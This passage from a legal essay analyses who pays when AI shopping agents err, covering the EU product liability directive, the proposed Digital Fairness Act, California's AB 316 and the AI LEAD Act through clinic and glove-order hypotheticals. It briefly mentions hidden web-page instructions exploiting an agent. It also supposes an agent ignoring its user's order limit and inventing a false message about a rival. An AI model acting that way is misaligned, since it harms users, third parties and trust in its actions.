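The other proposal passed as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, it covers products placed on the market after that date, so older ones stay under the 1985 rules. But online software changes constantly, and an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so lawyers may argue for some time about which rules cover a particular AI agent.

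Software now counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Several rules suit AI agents well:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- The manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise later, through updates or machine learning under its control.
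- If an attacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink. This could apply to hidden instructions on a web page.
- If a case is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect or its effect, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.
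- Manufacturers cannot exclude or cap this liability by contract.

A manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI models may well rely on this defence, although a member state can remove it for particular types of product.

These rules have three limits. Only human beings can claim. The harm has to be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether or not it is fit for use.

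### The gloves, the refrigerator and the rival under the directive

The clinic's loss on the gloves fails on all three points. The clinic is a business, the loss is purely financial, and software that orders too many gloves is unfit for its purpose but not unsafe. The directive lists purely financial loss among the types of damage that do not trigger liability on their own. The woman who wanted 10 boxes for her father and got 100 passes on the first point because she is a human being, but she has no claim either, since she lost only money.

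The rival's lost sales are also a purely financial loss, and the rival is a company. Rida mentions product liability as a possible route under European law against the provider of an AI agent if there is damage. That is correct, but "damage" excludes most of what goes wrong when software makes purchases.

The directive is more useful in the refrigerator example. It gives a service that controls a smart fridge's temperature as an example of a digital service that forms part of a product. If the clinic's AI agent lets the refrigerator warm up and spoils $2,700 worth of vaccines, the clinic can't claim under the directive, because it keeps the vaccines solely for its work. It has to rely on its contract or prove negligence. But if a patient falls ill after receiving a spoiled vaccine, the patient can claim from the supplier.

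Suppose instead that the woman's assistant runs the refrigerator in her kitchen and ruins $400 worth of her father's insulin. The insulin is private property, so he can claim from the company that sold the assistant and probably from the developer of the underlying model too. The 1985 rules did not cover property damage below €500, but the new ones have no minimum. They are also mandatory, so a clause limiting the supplier's liability to a year's fees would have no effect. A clinic that loses nearly seven times as much through the same malfunction depends on the terms of its contract.

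The rationale for that difference is that the directive exists to protect people, and businesses can negotiate and insure. But the clinic accepted the supplier's standard terms with no more bargaining than the woman did.

### Europe's options for automated contracting

The Commission has also considered the contracts that AI agents make. A commentary by the law firm Freshfields, *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025), identifies automated contracting as one of the issues in the Commission's review of consumer law. A case file by the news service MLex, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes options for private contracts, from writing the UNCITRAL text into EU legislation to non-binding model terms.

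So far the Commission has chosen the lighter option for dealings between businesses, and its expert group is drafting model terms. A regulation based on the Model Law would have been much stronger, because it would have made article 7 law in 27 countries at once. Model terms let the Commission avoid deciding whether to include article 8, the optional rule on unexpected actions, for member states whose laws of mistake differ.

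### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has proposed binding rules to protect consumers in the Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add rules on manipulative design, influencers, subscriptions and AI agents. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), neither the Parliament nor the Council of ministers had taken a position on the proposal the day after its publication. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so its rules on AI agents are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

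Those rules are in articles 26 and 27. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), they cover an "automated system", software that can act with legal effect for its user without needing human intervention. UNCITRAL chose the same term in 2024 and defined it similarly. Dolejš's Czech trade press article, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. It may therefore include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

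When a consumer first uses an AI agent, the supplier would have to make her choose whether the agent asks her to confirm every contract, asks only about contracts that meet criteria she has set, such as a price above a certain amount, or buys without asking. She could change the setting at any time. Before she confirms a contract, the agent would have to show her the price and the trader's identity.

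Under a separate rule, a supplier that is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the trader, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she chose the setting without confirmations. If the supplier earned commission on bulk glove orders, its assistant would therefore have to ask her before placing each one. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

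If the woman had set her assistant to ask about any order above $100, it would have had to show her the $900 order before placing it, and she would probably have noticed the extra boxes. If the assistant skipped that step, its supplier would have breached the regulation. Every such breach counts as an unfair commercial practice, so consumers can seek remedies and the supplier can be fined. If she had chosen to buy without confirmation, the supplier would have complied, and the two articles, as William Fry describes them, don't determine who pays for the extra boxes.

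The Commission knew about this gap before it published its proposal. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, found little in EU consumer law on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the supplier and the trader. Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work. Busch has called the rules on AI agents the most innovative part of the proposal. That is fair for loyalty, but the rules don't settle how to divide the losses.

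Other critics think the proposal asks too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, credits the proposal with real advances in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She cites the Commission's estimate that it could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, but objects that users would still do much of the work. The three settings are a good example, since many people will choose whichever gets them past the first screen. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and two other consumer-law scholars (2026) left open whether the proposal gives people who use AI agents a high level of protection.

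### California's AB 316

In October 2025 California adopted a short law on AI and civil claims, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The Assembly passed the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

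California law bars an argument that lawyers expect developers to try. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English courts to be slow to accept the same argument.

This argument is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A supplier may not tell the court that its software acted on its own, but it may argue that no careful company could have foreseen an order for ten times the limit. Much the same evidence would support both arguments. Judges will probably have to decide which one a defendant is really making, and California's appeal courts have given them little guidance so far.

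For the clinic, AB 316 changes almost nothing. If the clinic sues its supplier for negligence in California, the supplier can no longer argue that the software acted by itself. But the law preserves the main obstacles, the clause that caps the claim at $600 and the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the clinic would still bear $2,100. The law could even count against the clinic, because it "used" the AI agent and could not argue that the software acted by itself if the seller claimed to have been harmed by the order. A court might also decide that the law does not apply to an ordinary claim for the price of goods, because the legislature placed it beside California's general rule on negligence.

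AB 316 helps the rival slightly more, because the clinic can't defend itself by saying that the AI agent invented the message about discontinued gloves on its own. But the rival's claim for injurious falsehood would probably still fail, because no human at the clinic knew the message existed, and AB 316 does not supply a missing part of the rival's own case. A negligence claim would have to overcome a 2019 decision in which California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. If the AI agent had listed gloves under the rival's brand, the rival would have had a trade mark claim before AB 316 and would have the same claim now.

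### The Senate bill and the fight over pre-emption

In September 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about what a system does. The federal Attorney General and the states could sue too. The bill's definition of harm appears to include financial injury, so it would go further than the European directive. If so, it is the only law or proposal described here that might let the clinic sue the developer for its $2,700. The clinic would have to show that the software was defective and persuade a court that the bill protects a business that chose to use it.

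Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. In an undated overview, the law firm Linklaters finds no federal law that specifically addresses AI agents.

Congress has spent more effort on whether states may regulate AI. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption, and Congress can use it to clear away state laws on a subject even if it puts little in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar rule to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal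 a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on whether Congress legislates. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted a general pre-emption law, and AB 316 remains in force.

The House text exempted general laws that treat AI like everything else. It would probably have pre-empted AB 316, which applies only to AI, but would have left the ordinary law of negligence in place. This would have had little effect on the glove order. A pre-emption law that also covered negligence and contract claims would be far more serious because it could remove the clinic's $600 claim without replacing it. The AI LEAD Act would instead let states give people stronger protection than the federal rules do.

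### The four tests applied to statutes

The table applies the four tests of a settled rule to the question of who bears the loss when an AI agent causes harm.

| Law or proposal | Does it answer the question? | Whom does it reach? | Taken up? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | For injury and private property, yes; for financial loss, no | Human beings, including bystanders | 27 member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 | New, but the 1985 version lasted four decades |
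| Digital Fairness Act | Covers confirmation and conflicts of interest, not who pays | Consumers | Proposal only | Not yet law |
| AI Liability Directive | Would have eased proof | People and businesses | Withdrawn in 2025 | No |
| AB 316 | Removes one defence | Anyone suing in California | In force since January 2026 | Too early to tell |
| AI LEAD Act | Partly, and perhaps for financial loss | People harmed by AI in the United States | Not enacted | Not yet law |

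For an exploding bottle or a faulty heater, the 1985 directive passed all four tests, and no text in this field that legislatures left to the courts has done as well in as many countries. Its success depended on the question being fairly simple, since nearly everyone accepts that a person injured by a faulty heater deserves compensation. A clinic with too many gloves gets less sympathy, and statutes have left liability for purely financial loss as unsettled as the drafted texts have.

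### What only a statute can do

The strongest argument for legislation is that parties cannot waive a mandatory rule by contract, which can matter a great deal, as in the insulin example. Under the European Law Institute's draft terms, the stronger party can pick the option that suits it. Model laws can also contain mandatory rules, such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's protection for typing errors, but those rules bind people only because legislatures enacted them.

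Legislators also have a democratic mandate that drafting bodies lack. California's legislature decided unanimously that companies should not blame their software, so critics cannot dismiss that rule as the preference of a few professors. The AI Liability Directive was handled less democratically. The European Commission, which is not directly elected, withdrew it before elected representatives had voted, so its opponents won without a public record of who was on each side.

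Statutes can protect people who are not party to a contract. Under the European product liability directive, a bystander hurt by a product can claim against the manufacturer without ever having dealt with it, and no contract between a buyer and a seller could give the bystander that right. Who benefits depends on what the legislature chooses to cover.

Regulators can also act where losses like the clinic's are too small for anyone to sue. If a supplier's faulty assistant costs 10,000 customers $300 each, one authority can deal with the whole $3 million loss in a single case. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect many countries. Britain already has a comparable power under a statute that does not mention AI agents. Its Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law,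 can fine companies up to 10 per cent of global turnover, according to the law firm TLT. The authority has published guidance on AI agents, and another firm, Cripps, reports that it will not accept autonomy or technical complexity as a mitigating factor. This position is close to AB 316, but the regulator reached it without new legislation. Fines go to the public purse, so customers get their money back only if the authority also orders compensation or the company offers it.

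Only a legislature can make every supplier buy insurance. Under a similar British statute from 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor maker was at fault. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the proposed AI Liability Directive would only have reviewed the idea five years later, and the Product Liability Directive contains no such duty. This advantage of legislation is therefore still mostly theoretical for AI agents. Compulsory insurance would be expensive for shopping assistants, because insurers would have to price an error rate that suppliers have little reason to publish.

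### Speed, lobbying, repeal and fragmentation

Drafting a model law is hardly quicker than legislating, though critics of legislation usually begin with its slowness. The Model Law on Automated Contracting took six years to draft, and no State appears to have enacted it. The Product Liability Directive took four years and two months to get from a proposal to the day it applies. The Commission began reviewing consumer law for the digital age in 2022 and published its findings in October 2024. Tamim, in *Digital Fairness Act Newsletter*, followed the proposal's timetable as it slipped from early 2026 to the middle of the year, and the proposal appeared in November. AB 316 went from a bill to a law in force in about a year because it was short and changed little. A statute on who pays for unwanted gloves would have met more resistance.

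Lobbying affects both legislation and the American Law Institute's work. The technology industry opposed the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission later withdrew, and AI companies take part in the Institute's project. Legislatures at least leave a public record. Anyone can look up the 99 US senators who voted to keep state AI laws, but the Institute's current drafts are not public.

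A legislature can repeal or delay a law it has enacted. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and the following year postponed its start from February to June 2026. Congress could go further and pre-empt laws in all fifty states with a single vote. No legislature enacts a restatement, so none can repeal one, but Ohio has shown that a legislature can tell its courts to ignore it. European legislation has been more stable. The 1985 directive lasted four decades with modest changes, and the Digital Fairness Act would keep the substance of the 2005 rules it replaces.

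Technology may make statutes obsolete sooner than politics does. Busch points out that EU consumer law is written for a person looking at a screen. A trader has to make the consumer acknowledge the duty to pay, typically with a button, and must also provide a way to withdraw from the contract online. An AI agent that connects directly to the trader's software does not use the button. Busch suggests an equivalent signal for software, such as a "withdrawal API". UNCITRAL avoided this difficulty by drafting in general terms, but its rules are so general that a court can hardly tell which of several users an action should be attributed to.

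Separate legislatures also produce separate laws. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) favours a regulation partly because 27 national versions of the 2005 directive had led to differing interpretations. The Product Liability Directive instead forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than it is, unless it allows them to. The American answer is federal pre-emption, whose supporters reasonably object to suppliers having to follow fifty sets of rules. But the House's ban would have removed many laws without putting any rule in their place, whereas the two EU measures replace 27 versions with one.

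### Borrowing in both directions

Legislatures have borrowed a good deal from drafted texts. The 1985 directive followed American strict liability, which section 402A had done most to spread. Its test of the safety a person is entitled to expect resembles the American test of what an ordinary consumer would expect. The definition of AI in AB 316 closely follows one in a nonbinding recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

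In other cases the influence is plausible but hard to prove. The European Law Institute published a draft of a revised product liability directive in July 2022, two months before the Commission's proposal. Both extended the rules to digital products, but many other people were asking for the same change. The Digital Fairness Act's three settings resemble the confirmation rule in article 6 of the Institute's Model Rules for digital assistants, and its duty to disclose conflicts resembles article 12. The Commission had observers in the Institute's project, so it knew the rules, but it left out article 22, which would have moved the loss from an unexpected order away from the consumer.

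A statute can also set a minimum and call for a drafted text to supply the detail. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's *The Role of Soft Law in Digital Regulation* shows how this works in the EU's Data Act, which required the Commission to recommend model terms on data access. Article 13 protects businesses from unfair terms about data imposed by other businesses, and unfairness depends partly on good commercial practice. The model terms are voluntary, but if enough firms use them, they give a judge some evidence of good practice.

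The same method could deal with the glove order. A short statute could void any term that a supplier or large seller imposes on a customer and that departs grossly from good practice in AI contracting. It could also stop suppliers from capping their liability when an AI agent breaks a limit that its user clearly set. The clinic could then recover its whole $2,700 from the supplier, and the subscription price would rise to cover such claims. The drafted texts could cover the remaining details, such as how soon the clinic must object and who pays to return the boxes. Legislators seldom have time to write such rules well, and businesses may sensibly want to change them.

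A judge applying such a statute would need a standard to compare the imposed term with. The European Law Institute's draft gives parties ten combinations of options with very different results, so almost any term could pass as good practice. To provide a standard, the drafters would have to recommend one option for firms that have not negotiated, and so make the choice about losses that they have so far left to the parties.

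AB 316 needs a different kind of supplement. It stops a supplier from blaming its software, but a court must still decide what a careful supplier would have done. A Californian judge could take that standard from the American Law Institute's Principles without new legislation, though the Principles would apply to the $2,700 only by analogy.
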